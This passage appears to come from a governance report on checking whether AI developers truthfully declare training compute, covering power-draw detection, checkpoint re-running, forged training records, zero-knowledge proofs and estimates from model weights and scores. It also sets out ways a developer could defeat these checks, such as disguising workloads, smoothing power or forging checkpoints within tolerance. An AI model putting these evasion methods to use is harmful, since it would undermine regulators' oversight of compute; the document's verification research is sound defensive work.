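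The three researchers therefore used Viterbi tracking, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a changing frequency. It divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, and compares each frequency with the typical level in that frame. It then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each:

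score = (sum of contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

The contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the power at a frequency and the frame's median power. Every step to a neighbouring frequency subtracts one point from the path's score, so the path can follow a strong signal that drifts slowly but gains little by jumping between random peaks. One simulated inference recording scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

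This method detected at least 96% of runs at every level of drift tested, but the meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A meter that filters out rapid changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second. Averaging over a full second cut detection to 32%, because each reading then covers about one high phase and one low phase, which largely cancel out.

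Ordinary power records are too coarse to show training's power signature. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a site with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 accelerators, where rack power supplies average their readings over one second and the monitoring system logs them every few seconds. Utility readings at 15-minute intervals are far less frequent.

If a verifier judged every five-minute recording separately, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about three false alarms a day. The researchers also tested a rule that adds up evidence from successive recordings and raises an alarm only when the total passes a threshold. This rule gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that had no main training run. These rates apply to the simulated facility, and a verifier would have to recalibrate the threshold at a real one.

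### Comparing current with the declared work

Kimpson's detector needs no examples of training. The verifier first records the chip while it does only declared work, which in this experiment was sitting idle, reading prompts and generating text. The software summarises each five-second window with 25 measurements, such as the spread of frequencies and the regularity of the current. It learns which combinations are normal and scores each new window by how unusual it is. A second set of recordings of declared work determines how high a score must be for the software to flag the window. An alarm starts when the software flags three of five consecutive windows, which begin one second apart.

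On the test day, Kimpson ran training episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes during periods declared as inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recordings captured in full, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

A single false alarm in 8.8 hours is only weak evidence that false alarms are rare during inference, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The false alarm came during idle time. The monitor raised none during the 0.475 hours (about 28 minutes) of declared inference, but so short a test is statistically compatible with up to 6.3 false alarms an hour.

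This monitor's alarm indicates undeclared work of any kind, not just training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during non-AI work that Kimpson had not declared. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts inspectors to ask questions but does not by itself establish a violation.

Learning from declared work avoids a problem with classifiers, which may not recognise legitimate work missing from their training data. Kimpson tested two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on the new recordings. The version trained with extra examples of disguised training labelled every window of prompt reading as training, while the version trained without them labelled only 2.4% of the windows as training. Both research teams used an H200 and the same type of probe.

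The new method depends instead on good recordings of the declared work. In a small side test, a monitor using a reference recorded on one day flagged 29% of the same text generation on other days. If the verifier forgets to record a type of work, the monitor usually raises an alarm whenever the chip does it. With only text generation in the reference, the monitor signalled an alarm for 99.97% of idle time. A more dangerous mistake was to include idle recordings when setting the threshold but not when teaching the software what was normal. This raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and it raised no false alarms. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recordings and regularly run known training to check that the monitor still responds.

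### From single chips to data centres

Ansari's April 2026 review found that no published study had measured false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Ansari considered these rates necessary before regulators could rely on the method. The later papers report some, but none from a real facility with thousands of accelerators. The largest measured runs used eight GPUs, and the facility results come entirely from a model of power use. The training part of that model draws on published measurements, but the researchers devised the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. Disguising workloads lowered detection rates in some tests, to between 27% and 88% for the studies' main detectors in the hardest cases.

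Power smoothing may be a more common obstacle, because operators have good reason to avoid large power swings, which can destabilise the grid and damage equipment. At the site with 83,000 GB200s, engineers used software to keep the chips' power draw steady between bursts of calculation. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that this "completely mitigated" the pulses from training and reduced performance by less than 3%. A facility meter might therefore show no pulses even when the operator is not trying to hide anything.

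Batteries can have the same effect, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* does not model a battery large enough to flatten the load. A verifier could put a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, since the battery would charge and discharge in time with the training. Software smoothing is harder to work around because it changes the power the chips themselves draw. The verifier has to know what smoothing a site uses before treating a flat reading as evidence that no training took place.

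Asynchronous training, in which chips do not all wait for each other at every step, may leave a weaker rhythm in power draw, or none. The three researchers designed their tracker for synchronous runs. In a small simulated test of an irregular asynchronous run, three other detection rules caught between 47% and 100% of recordings, which is too wide a range to rely on.

Some other loads draw power in a rhythm like training's. The researchers simulated several, including a repetitive non-AI program, inference requests arriving at regular intervals and a power controller switching up and down. The same three rules labelled each of them as training at least 97% of the time. On a real A100, they found that the card's power management produced a signal at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second when the load varied. They suggest that verifiers keep a list of such signals for each facility, as gravitational-wave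 researchers do for their instruments. No one yet knows how often these loads would cause false alarms in working data centres.

### Checking the dates of a declared run

A power signature could help test the example claim if the verifier had access to the site and a suitable meter on the 10,000-accelerator cluster before training began. The rhythm should start on the declared date and last for about 24 days, and any interruptions should match the failures and restarts in the scheduler log. If the omitted hours ran on the same cluster, the rhythm would appear for about ten more days.

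Suppose the developer says the cluster was serving users during those ten days, which contain 3,000 five-minute recordings. At the simulated error rates, the detector would flag about 30 of them if the cluster was serving users, and at least 2,880 if it was running undisguised synchronous training. These counts would still differ if the real error rates were considerably worse.

The evidence is less clear if the meter covers the whole site, because the detector will also pick up any other training running at the same time. It cannot identify which rhythm belongs to the declared model or measure how large each run is, so a meter on the cluster is much more useful.

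Grid readings might help to recognise a training run spread over several sites. Chaudhary and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in power at different substations follows a common pattern. For three substations, their index is one third when the loads vary independently and one when they move together. They use standard one-second readings and have tested the method on a simulated grid with three AI data centres. They designed it to help grid operators keep supplies reliable, but a verifier could use it to look for an undisclosed site whose power use rises and falls with that of a declared one.

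If the developer says the extra ten days went into a model it later abandoned, neither the rhythm of the power draw nor a cloud provider's readings of chip activity would help check that claim. The verifier would have to examine the checkpoints.

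## Tracing a released model to its training runs and checkpoints

Checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that a developer saves during training, can help show whether the extra hours went into the released model or an abandoned one. Each checkpoint results from training the previous one on more data, so a verifier who has two neighbouring checkpoints and the data used between them can repeat that training and check whether the result matches the later checkpoint.

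### The file a verifier would want

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) calls the record of a training run its training transcript. The transcript contains the settings needed to reproduce the run, the training data in the order the developer used it, and the checkpoints saved during training. A verifier would need a few more items to trace a model that is already on sale.

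| Item | What the verifier can do with it |
|---|---|
| Run and job identifiers | Match each stretch of training to accelerator-hours in the scheduler log |
| Code, settings and random seeds | Repeat any part of the training |
| Data in training order | Count the tokens and feed the same data to a repeated run |
| Dated hashes of the checkpoints | Confirm that nobody has replaced a checkpoint since |
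| Loss curve (the model's prediction error over time) | Look for jumps that suggest a break in the record |
| Parent models and sources of generated data | Find earlier computation that may count towards this model |
| Steps from the last checkpoint to the released weights | Confirm that the product came from this run |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. A developer can therefore commit to a checkpoint's weights without revealing them by sending the verifier a hash on the day it saves the checkpoint. Hashes it produces only after an inquiry begins are much weaker evidence, because it may have fabricated the checkpoints in the meantime.

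Developers often convert weights to a less precise number format before deploying a model. The released file then has a different hash from the last checkpoint even if the developer is honest, so the verifier has to repeat the conversion to connect the two.

Storing the checkpoints takes a considerable but manageable amount of space. If the model in the example claim has 100 billion parameters in total, its weights take up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each. At one training step a second, the declared run has 2.1 million steps. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would divide the run into 2,100 segments and take about 420 terabytes. Shavit notes that the developer should also keep the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. This would take additional storage.

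### Re-running a sample of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking training in this way. They mainly wanted to help developers prove ownership of stolen models and check work done by untrusted machines. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the listed data until the next checkpoint is due, and compares the two sets of weights. A later version of the test measures the mismatch as:

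error = distance between the repeated and reported checkpoints ÷ average distance the weights moved during the segment

The error is zero if the two match perfectly. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance set in advance.

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier checks a random sample of segments. If a share p of the segments is false, and re-running a false segment always exposes it, the chance of finding at least one in n attempts is:

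chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the same formula for checks on a model's answers. The table applies it to the declared run.

| Share of segments that are false | 10 re-run | 30 re-run | 100 re-run | 300 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
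| 5% | 40.1% | 78.5% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 63.4% | 95.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| Accelerator-hours needed | 28,000 | 83,000 | 278,000 | 833,000 |

The number of re-runs needed for a given chance of detection depends on the share of false segments, not on the size of the run. Shorter segments therefore reduce the compute needed for checking. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, re-running 100 segments would take about 28,000 accelerator-hours instead of 278,000, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints.

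### Rounding errors and forged checkpoints

The verifier needs a tolerance because repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers round each result, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. Accelerators add numbers in whatever order their parallel parts finish, and the small differences grow from step to step.

A forger can exploit the tolerance. Jia and colleagues had argued that forging a training record takes at least as much work as training the model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that it can take much less. An earlier group had proposed inventing checkpoints so close together that the distance between them falls within the tolerance. Fang and colleagues found that a verifier could defeat this attack by using shorter segments, but they devised attacks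 that required less computation and worked under every version of the check they tried.

Fang and colleagues also found a weakness in a shortcut from the original paper, in which the verifier re-ran only the segments with the largest weight changes. An attacker could ensure that the verifier checked only updates the attacker had prepared. Choosing segments at random should prevent this attack, but not the one that exploits the tolerance. They conclude that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how deep learning finds its solutions. Two years later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to such forgeries as unsolved.

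Proof-of-learning is meant to show that a developer did at least a certain amount of training, which is what a model's owner has to prove against a thief, but a verifier enforcing a legal threshold needs to know that the developer did no more than it declared. The developer in the example claim has a genuine record of 3 million steps and wants to pass off a false record of 2.1 million. Shavit points out that such a developer is a harder opponent than a thief, because it knows the true history and may be willing to spend more than the original training cost on a forgery.

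Removing the rounding differences would help. In the June 2026 preprint *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that software settings can make training exactly repeatable but slow it by 1.6% to 8.2%. These figures are for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. The same slowdown would add between 93,000 and 478,000 accelerator-hours to the declared run. The slowdown could be much greater where several chips share the work of a single layer, because the repeatable settings reduce communication speed between the chips by 64% to 89%.

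Cankaya expects a solution that uses fewer resources. If the developer records the chip type, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips and how many requests it processed together, a verifier can reproduce the order of the additions afterwards, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for the answers of a 4-billion-parameter model, but not for training.

### Where 900,000 steps could disappear

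The example claim omits about 900,000 training steps, or 6 trillion tokens. The best test depends on where in the record the developer left them out.

If the declared record stops after 2.1 million steps but the released weights come from step 3 million, the record doesn't connect its last checkpoint to the released model. The verifier should always check this final link in full, because a random sample could easily miss it.

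A developer could hide the first 900,000 steps of training by presenting the resulting weights as the random numbers from which training started. Shavit would prevent this by requiring developers to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a public random number generator, so that a verifier can regenerate them. A model that starts from another model's weights cannot pass this test. Under the scheme of Jia and colleagues, such a model would also need a valid record for the model it started from.

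The developer could put the false segment in the middle of the run by joining an early part to a later part, so that only one of the 2,100 segments is false. Re-running 100 random segments would have less than a 5% chance of including it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tested a similar trick by joining the checkpoints of two separate runs. The weights moved abnormally far at the join, which gave the verifier a reason to re-run that segment. The weights from two parts of the same run may be closer together, so the jump could be less obvious.

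A developer can hide the jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints, averaging the weights on either side of it. Choi and colleagues tested for this without retraining the model. A model usually fits a piece of text best just after training on it, then gradually forgets it. At each checkpoint, the verifier looks for this pattern by comparing the model's error on a sample of the listed data with its error on text kept out of training. The pattern was missing from the invented checkpoints, so the test caught them. This test and their check on the starting weights and data order together use about 1.3% of the original training compute.

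If the developer mixes undeclared data into every segment, so that it trains on about 43% more data than it lists, the memory test cannot detect this because the verifier does not know which extra texts to look for. Re-running a segment can detect it. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more data of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more of a different kind, the repeated training gave visibly different weights. If every segment contains undeclared data, re-running one should be enough.

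Choi and colleagues admit that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. The omission in the example claim is too large to hide this way. To fit 6 trillion tokens into 5% of the segments, the developer would have to add more than eight times the declared data to each. It could suppress the resulting jump in the weights by skipping an equal amount of declared data, but then the segment would contain no more computation than the developer reported.

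These results are encouraging, but they come from small experiments. Choi and colleagues trained one model themselves, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using less than a millionth of the compute in the example claim. They call their methods an opening proposal and do not claim they are provably secure. For example, a developer might disguise a suspicious jump by temporarily lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

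The checks on the starting weights and data order also assume that the developer knows its data in advance, so they do not apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its data during training. Even a verifier who successfully re-runs every segment learns nothing about the computation that produced synthetic training data. To learn about that computation, the verifier needs a separate record of the model that generated the data.

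### Testing the abandoned-model explanation

Suppose the developer's file leads from a random start, through 2,100 segments that all pass the tests, to the released weights. Then the developer cannot have spent the extra 2.5 million hours training those weights, and the explanation about an abandoned model becomes believable. If the developer continued training the model, disliked the result and released the earlier checkpoint, the file should show that too.

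This reasoning depends on the developer not having forged the file. Shavit therefore proposes that the chips record evidence themselves. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would hash the part of the model in its memory and store the hash where the owner cannot change it. An inspector who later examined the chip would ask the developer for the matching weights and a record of the training that produced them. If the released model was in memory during the ten undeclared days, the developer would have to produce a false training record for those exact weights or refuse to answer.

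If the inspector picked 22 chips at random from the developer's fleet of 50,000, there would be a 95% chance of finding a snapshot from the omitted training. Shavit assumes that each chip stores one snapshot every ten days on average, so each of the 10,000 chips used during the ten undeclared days would have about a 65% chance of storing at least one. These numbers would change if the developer spread the work differently. The scheme also depends on chips with tamper-resistant software, and Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

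Cankaya's design requires no changes to the chips. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers, hash it and send only the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the traffic and a list of what each part was. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the developer must supply the original data inside a sealed computing environment on its own premises. Machines trusted by each side repeat the work there and release a result only if their outputs match.

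The verifier would then have a record of the ten days the developer did not declare. Those days make up 30% of the cluster's time on the model, so ten challenges spread evenly over that time would have a 97% chance of including at least one from those days. The developer could label the traffic from those days as belonging to an abandoned model, but it would have to supply data consistent with that label.

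Cankaya wrote the draft for rival states that assume the other side will cheat, and published it to invite corrections. It covers in detail a request to a finished model, but training is harder to monitor. The taps would have to surround the whole training cluster or handle the enormous flow of data between its chips. A hardware fault can also cause a check to fail, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to tell a fault from an attempt to cheat.

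### Proving training without revealing it

All these methods require the developer to let someone else's machine process its data, code and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it is cryptographic evidence that a calculation was done correctly, and anyone can check it without seeing the private inputs.

Proofs of training are difficult to use because they require so much computation. One system took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single forward pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters, according to Cankaya. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues repeat an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving training would take about 500,000 times as much work as the training itself. At that rate, proving the declared run would occupy all 50,000 of the developer's accelerators for about 6,700 years. Existing systems also replace the arithmetic that chips use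 with a simplified kind, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one that took place.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid most of this cost by proving only small random samples. During training, the developer would publish hashes of intermediate results, and a network tap would provide an outside record. For each step the verifier picked, the developer would repeat the step on ordinary chips and prove that selected numbers were correct. Checking 4,605 numbers would almost certainly expose an error that affected 1% of the numbers in the step. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly from making the training exactly repeatable.

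One version of the proof is designed for compute thresholds. The developer commits to a maximum before training, and each step's proof adds that step's operations to a running total:

total after this step = total after the previous step + operations in this step ≤ declared maximum

In the example claim, each step takes about 4e18 FLOP, and the true run had 3 million steps. If the developer had committed to a maximum of 1e25 FLOP, it could not have produced a valid proof for any step after step 2.5 million. It could have kept training without producing proofs, but then the released weights would not match the last proven checkpoint.

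This is still only a design, and its authors expect a usable prototype to take about 36 months. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which they say nobody has done for a model with even a million parameters. They presumably mean proofs that use the chips' own arithmetic, since they also describe a system that proves single steps of a limited kind of fine-tuning on a much larger model. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres.

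*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a "proof of training" protocol that certifies how a committed checkpoint performs on a test the auditor chooses. Despite its name, the protocol does not establish how much computation went into the checkpoint, so an auditor would need other evidence for that.

### Connecting the last checkpoint to the model on sale

When a developer offers a model only as an online service, the verifier also has to know that customers are getting the model described in the file. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic and several partners released in late 2026, can provide evidence of this by producing a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model generated a particular reply.

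The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash. Each later proof shows that a particular reply from the model came from those weights. A verifier who watched the developer calculate the commitment from the last checkpoint could then ask for proofs of randomly chosen replies. If the service had used a different model for 1% of replies, 300 proofs would have a 95% chance of revealing it, provided the developer could not tell in advance which replies the verifier would choose.

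Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. Calculating the commitment took about 39 minutes. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. That is too much computation to prove every reply, but at the reported speed of 110 tokens a second, one H100 could produce 300 such proofs in about 47 minutes.

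Hiding the weights is important for commercial models. *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing system, estimates that about 20,000 of its own proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and recommends the system for models whose weights are already public. It also notes that the FlashProve tests used a 4-bit version of Maverick. A verifier relying on such a version would have to repeat the conversion from the original checkpoint before treating the two as the same model.

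The software is not ready for use as legal evidence. The team proved the protocol secure with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a follow-up design for commercial services, still fixes the weights by publishing the commitment before anyone requests a proof.

None of this is evidence of how the developer obtained the weights. In the example claim, the model's proofs would be equally valid whether its training took 8.4e24 or 1.2e25 FLOP.

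## What the model itself reveals about its training compute

Re-running parts of the training requires the developer's checkpoints, code and data. A verifier without them may still have the finished model's weights or be able to send it questions. The weights show how large the model is, and tests show how well it performs, but the verifier has to infer how much data the developer trained it on.

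### Parameters but not tokens

A weight file is a set of numerical arrays whose sizes add up to the total number of parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, the settings supplied with the file also show how many experts process each token, so a reader can calculate the number of active parameters. If a developer reported 10 billion parameters for a dense model with 100 billion, anyone with the file could detect the error.

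The example claim gives the correct number of parameters, so the only unknown is the number of tokens. Developers train models of the same size on very different amounts of data. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists four models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 1, 9, 11 and 15 trillion tokens. It also lists three Qwen3 models, all trained on 36 trillion.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters would take 1.2e24 FLOP on 2 trillion tokens and 2.2e25 FLOP on 36 trillion tokens. The model would cross the European threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. To test the example claim, the verifier therefore has to distinguish a model trained on 14 trillion tokens from one trained on 20 trillion.

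### Predicting the loss

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models grow and train on more data, and researchers call this regularity a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula, often called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained:

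loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text isn't perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by its limited training.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart and refitted the formula. It found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published coefficients less accurate.

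| Coefficients | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Refitted in 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 |

For a model with 100 billion parameters, the two sets of coefficients predict these losses:

| Training tokens | Training compute | Loss, 2022 coefficients | Loss, 2024 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 1.2e24 FLOP | 1.9116 | 1.9552 |
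| 14 trillion (reported) | 8.4e24 FLOP | 1.8496 | 1.9216 |
| 20 trillion (true) | 1.2e25 FLOP | 1.8414 | 1.9176 |
| 36 trillion | 2.2e25 FLOP | 1.8297 | 1.9121 |

The omitted 6 trillion tokens lower the predicted loss by about 0.008 with the first set of coefficients and 0.004 with the second. The two sets' predictions differ by more than 0.07 whether or not those tokens are included. Besiroglu and colleagues could read each loss from the chart only to within about 0.01, and their estimate of E alone has a standard error of 0.03.

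A small error in the loss becomes a large error in the token count. If the refitted formula were correct to within 0.01, a verifier who measured the true model's loss could get an answer anywhere from 9 trillion to 65 trillion tokens, or 5.3e24 to 3.9e25 FLOP.

The example model is also far outside the range of the data used to fit the formula. It has about six times as many parameters as the largest models Hoffmann and colleagues used, and even its reported training run is 28 times as long as their longest. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that the formula could not accurately fit models trained for far longer than usual, and suggests that the formula overestimates how much extra data helps. If so, the real difference between training on 14 and 20 trillion tokens is even smaller than the formula predicts.

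*Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that may do better. Its errors are mostly lower, and in one comparison the Chinchilla formula's error was more than twice as high when predicting the effect of more data. But a verifier who can choose between formulas can get different compute estimates for the same model.

### Other reasons for a different loss

Two models' losses can differ by much more than 0.008 for reasons unrelated to the amount of training. One is the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average token of English web text was 4.43 bytes long with the tokenizer for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and 4.68 with MiniMax's. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so even if two models predicted the text equally well, this difference would raise a loss of 1.85 per token by about 0.10. The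 verifier can correct for it by measuring loss per byte.

The choice of test text matters even more. Chinchilla's loss was 0.337 bits per byte on computer code and 1.111 on mathematics exercises. A verifier can use the same text for every model, but a model trained on more code will still have a lower loss on code.

Training methods are harder to correct for because the verifier can't see them. Hoffmann and colleagues got lower losses with a newer version of their optimizer, and clearly worse results when they planned the learning rate for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one. A model trained on 14 trillion carefully chosen tokens could also match one trained on 20 trillion poorer ones. Most released models have also been fine-tuned, which changes how well they predict ordinary text.

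A verifier with the developer's data and methods could train a series of small models and fit a scaling law for that recipe alone. This would remove most of these differences, but the verifier could also use the same data and methods to re-run segments of the actual training, which is a much stronger test.

### Estimating compute from test scores

Outside researchers often have only a model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how to estimate training compute from these scores. For each benchmark, researchers fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute they know. They then find the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question. To check the curves, they leave out some results and see whether the estimates remain reasonable. Epoch AI used this method for 11 models in its database,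 including GPT-4o.

Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* shows how steep such curves can be. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 1e24 FLOP. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, it rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter.

The gap between 8.4e24 and 1.2e25 FLOP is about 15% of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. It would raise the MATH score by about 2.6 points and the GPQA Diamond score by about 1.9 points, which is fewer than four of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. Averaging many benchmarks reduces the effect of luck on individual questions, but not the effect of better training methods, which can raise all the scores together. Benchmarks that strong models have nearly mastered are of little use because more compute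 barely raises scores that are already near the top.

Epoch AI rates the uncertainty of every entry in its database. Its best rating, "Confident", means the estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value. Even with that rating, an estimate of 8.4e24 FLOP would have a range of 2.8e24 to 2.5e25 FLOP. Epoch's description doesn't include a typical error for estimates based on benchmarks.

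Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024, also use the scores of existing models. They assume that each family of models converts compute into capability at its own rate. They could help a verifier who had already audited several of a developer's earlier models, provided that the developer had not changed its methods. The verifier cannot use them to calculate compute for a new family, because its rate is unknown. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) avoids the assumption about rates by combining scores from different benchmarks into a single capability scale without using compute. The scale makes models easier to compare, but converting a model's position on it into FLOP requires the same assumption.

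### The same score from less compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less compute. Estimates of this algorithmic progress range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, partly because some are based on loss on text and others on how little compute a later model needs to match an earlier one's benchmark scores.

Suppose a verifier's reference models are a year old, and the example model's scores correspond to 1.2e25 FLOP on their curve. The second column below shows how much compute a model with current methods would need to reach those scores. The third shows how long progress would take to make up the 43% difference between the true and reported totals.

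| Pace of progress | Compute needed one year later | Time to make up a 43% difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 4e24 FLOP | 4 months |
| 10 times a year | 1.2e24 FLOP | 2 months |
| 60 times a year | 2e23 FLOP | 1 month |

Even at the slowest pace, a developer whose methods were four months ahead of the reference models could therefore truthfully report 8.4e24 FLOP for a model that scores like a 1.2e25 FLOP one. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by using reference models of similar efficiency. When it studied leading models from 2024, for example, it left out reference models less efficient than the Llama 3 family. But the verifier has to judge the unknown model's efficiency before knowing its compute.

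Training after the main run can also raise scores at little cost. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, cite estimates that such improvements can match a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. They say fine-tuning usually costs around 1% as much as the main run. Reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training since then, and its effect on scores varies by task. Scores also depend on how long the model computes before answering, but a verifier can at least set the same limit for every model.

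A distilled model can also score highly with a low but correct compute figure, because the European rules leave out the parent model's training. A developer that underreported its compute could therefore falsely claim distillation to explain scores that look too high for the reported figure.

Synthetic data causes the opposite problem, because the developer may have to count compute that leaves no trace in the model. Compute used to generate discarded samples counts under the Commission's guidelines, but the weights depend only on the samples the developer kept. Another developer could obtain the same samples with much less compute and train an identical model. Reinforcement learning causes a similar problem when most of the compute goes into generating attempts, as it did for AlphaGo Zero.

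### Looking for training volume in the weights

A few researchers have looked in a model's weights for signs of how much it was trained. The most direct proposal uses quantisation, storing the weights in a less precise number format. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found that quantisation does more damage to models trained on more data. Early in training the weights are still changing a lot, so small rounding errors matter little, but later the model depends on finer differences between weights.

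The study measured this damage on more than 1,500 quantised checkpoints, mainly from Pythia, a set of open models with published training histories. It fitted this formula, in which P is the number of bits per weight:

rise in loss = 0.017 × D^0.5251 ÷ (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967)

The formula predicts that quantising the example model to 4 bits would raise its loss by 0.22 if it had been trained on 14 trillion tokens and by 0.26 if it had been trained on 20 trillion. The difference of about 0.04 is at least five times the difference in ordinary loss. The choice of test text also matters less, because the verifier compares the model with a quantised copy of itself. The results were almost identical on the two sets of text the researchers tried.

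But the Pythia checkpoints had seen at most 206 billion tokens, and the example model was actually trained on almost 100 times as many. An error of about 20% in the predicted rise would hide the omission, and the study's own figures differ by more than this. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits, its printed formula predicts a rise of 0.2 after about 10 trillion tokens, while its table of predictions gives 17 trillion tokens for the same rise.

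*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) also casts doubt on the explanation. It found that in open models the damage from quantization rises sharply when the developer lowers the learning rate near the end of training, regardless of how much data the model has seen. It concludes that differences in learning rate account for most of the apparent effect of data. Averaging the weights of several runs reduced the damage, so a developer could make a model look less trained through an ordinary engineering choice.

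Zhang and colleagues studied embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in a model. Training usually moves a token's embedding away from its starting values, so the embedding's size gives some indication of how often the token appeared. The researchers calibrated this relationship on ordinary tokens, whose frequency they had estimated from 540 megabytes of public text. They then used it to estimate how often certain rare tokens, each representing a single byte, had appeared in the training data of four open models.

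The method could identify tokens that had never appeared in the training data. In all four models, the embeddings of 13 bytes that cannot occur in valid text showed no sign of training. Its frequency estimates were less reliable. The typical estimate was within about 12% of the one from public text for one model and within a factor of four for another, but it was more than 50 times too low for the other two. In those two models, embeddings stop growing and start to shrink once a token becomes common enough.

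Even a perfect version of this method would estimate only a token's share of the training data, not the total number of tokens, which the verifier needs. To convert shares into counts for Qwen3.8, Zhang and colleagues had to use the total that Alibaba had reported for an earlier generation, 36 trillion tokens.

Other methods estimate roughly how far training has progressed. *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress* (2020) matched the weights of small neural networks to the epoch, or pass through the training data, they came from. A verifier would need similar reference models with known training histories, which would be very expensive at 100 billion parameters. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes a tool that places each layer of a network in one of six phases, from weights that look random to weights that have lost most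 of their information because training constrained them too strongly (over-regularisation). The tool needs no training data, but its phases are qualitative and can't be converted to a number of tokens.

### Choosing which models to audit

Tests on the finished model are more useful when the claim is wrong by a large factor. If the developer had reported 1.2e23 FLOP, a hundredth of the true figure, that would be enough to train a 100-billion-parameter model on only 200 billion tokens, or two per parameter. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a similar ratio, but it would be hard to explain how a current model reached competitive scores with so little data. Distillation or unusually good methods might account for some of the gap, so the regulator would have grounds to ask for training records but not yet to find a violation.

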